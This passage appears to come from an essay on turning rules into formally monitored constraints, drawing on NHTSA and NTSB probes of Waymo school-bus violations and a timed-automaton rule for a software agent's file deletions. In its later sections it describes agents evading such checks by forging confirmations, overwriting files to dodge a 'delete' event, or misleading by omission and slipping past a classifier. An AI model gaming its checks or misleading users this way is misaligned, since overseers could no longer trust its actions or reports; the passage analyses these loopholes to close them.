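The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety researcher Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

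On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

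The later incidents show that the update didn't remove every cause, but not whether violations became more or less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year has passed since the update, so comparing the rates would require the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) describes a recall with a similar mix of causes. Waymo reports that its cars entered freeway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The remedy improves recognition and changes the priorities. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the car acts before the proposition is certain.

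### What regulators ask for

The duty to stop for a school bus comes from state law, which in Austin is the Texas Transportation Code. NHTSA treated the violations as a possible safety defect. Its 2025 investigation covers how Waymo designs its system to comply with school-bus laws and how well the system follows them, and NHTSA questioned the company about this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The 2026 query covers whether the remedy is adequate. NHTSA did not set a permitted rate of violations or ask for a formal specification or a proof in either the document that opened the 2025 investigation or the 2026 query.

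Police can also act on individual violations. Alves and colleagues noted in 2021 that in Arizona the operator of an automated vehicle may receive a citation if the vehicle breaks traffic law. They examined PAS 1882, a British standard for collecting data in vehicle trials, and found that it didn't cover when and how a vehicle had applied the rules of the road. Investigators would need such records to tell whether the vehicle had ranked its duties wrongly or misread a signal.

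### Which other constraints fit the method

The same approach can apply to agents that don't drive. Consider a software agent with the rule "confirm within 5 seconds before deleting". The English is ambiguous, since it could also mean that the user has 5 seconds to answer. If it means that the user must have confirmed the deletion of file f at most 5 seconds earlier, the formula is

□(delete(f) → O[0,5 s] confirm(f))

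A timed automaton with two locations, Idle and Armed, and one clock z can enforce the confirmation rule. A confirmation moves the automaton from Idle to Armed and resets z. The automaton permits a deletion only in Armed and only while z ≤ 5. It then returns to Idle, so each confirmation covers one deletion.

This rule has loopholes as well. The agent might write the confirmation itself, or empty the file by overwriting it, which produces no "delete" event. The designer can close these loopholes by accepting confirmations only from the user's interface and by counting every call that destroys a file's contents as a deletion. An agent that never deletes anything also complies, but that is usually only an inconvenience.

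The rule "do not mislead" has no formula comparable to those for traffic rules. Whether a statement misleads depends on what the listener already knows and comes to believe, and neither appears in a log. An answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. The agent also has no safe default action, because silence can mislead too.

To suit this method, a constraint must meet these conditions:

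1. Recorded events or measurements determine whether each proposition is true, with a known error rate.
2. The agent can't change the propositions except by doing what the rule intends.
3. Any violation becomes definite at some finite moment, such as a forbidden event or a missed deadline.
4. The agent has a permitted action in every state it can reach, or a fallback where it has none.
5. The specification lists the exceptions and says which duty takes priority in a conflict.
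6. If a proof depends on how others behave, the specification states those assumptions and something monitors them.

| Condition | Confirm before deleting | Stay stopped for a school bus | Do not mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable propositions | yes, from the log | only through a classifier or a remote assistant | no |
| Agent can't manipulate them | yes, if only the user can confirm | yes, for the bus's signals | no, it influences what the listener believes |
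| Violation definite at a finite moment | yes | yes | often not |
| Permitted action available | yes, not deleting | yes, remaining stopped | not always |
| Conflicts ranked | easy to do | for making way, since the 2025 update | no, brevity and privacy can both compete with it |

A trained classifier could supply a proposition called "misleading", but a proof would then be about the classifier's output, as with "seen" at the junction. Training an agent against that output would also reward misleading statements that the classifier does not flag.

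An engineer can still extract a narrower rule that meets the conditions, for example that every figure the agent reports must match the output of an earlier tool call. A shield could enforce this rule exactly, but the agent could still mislead the user by leaving out the most important figure.
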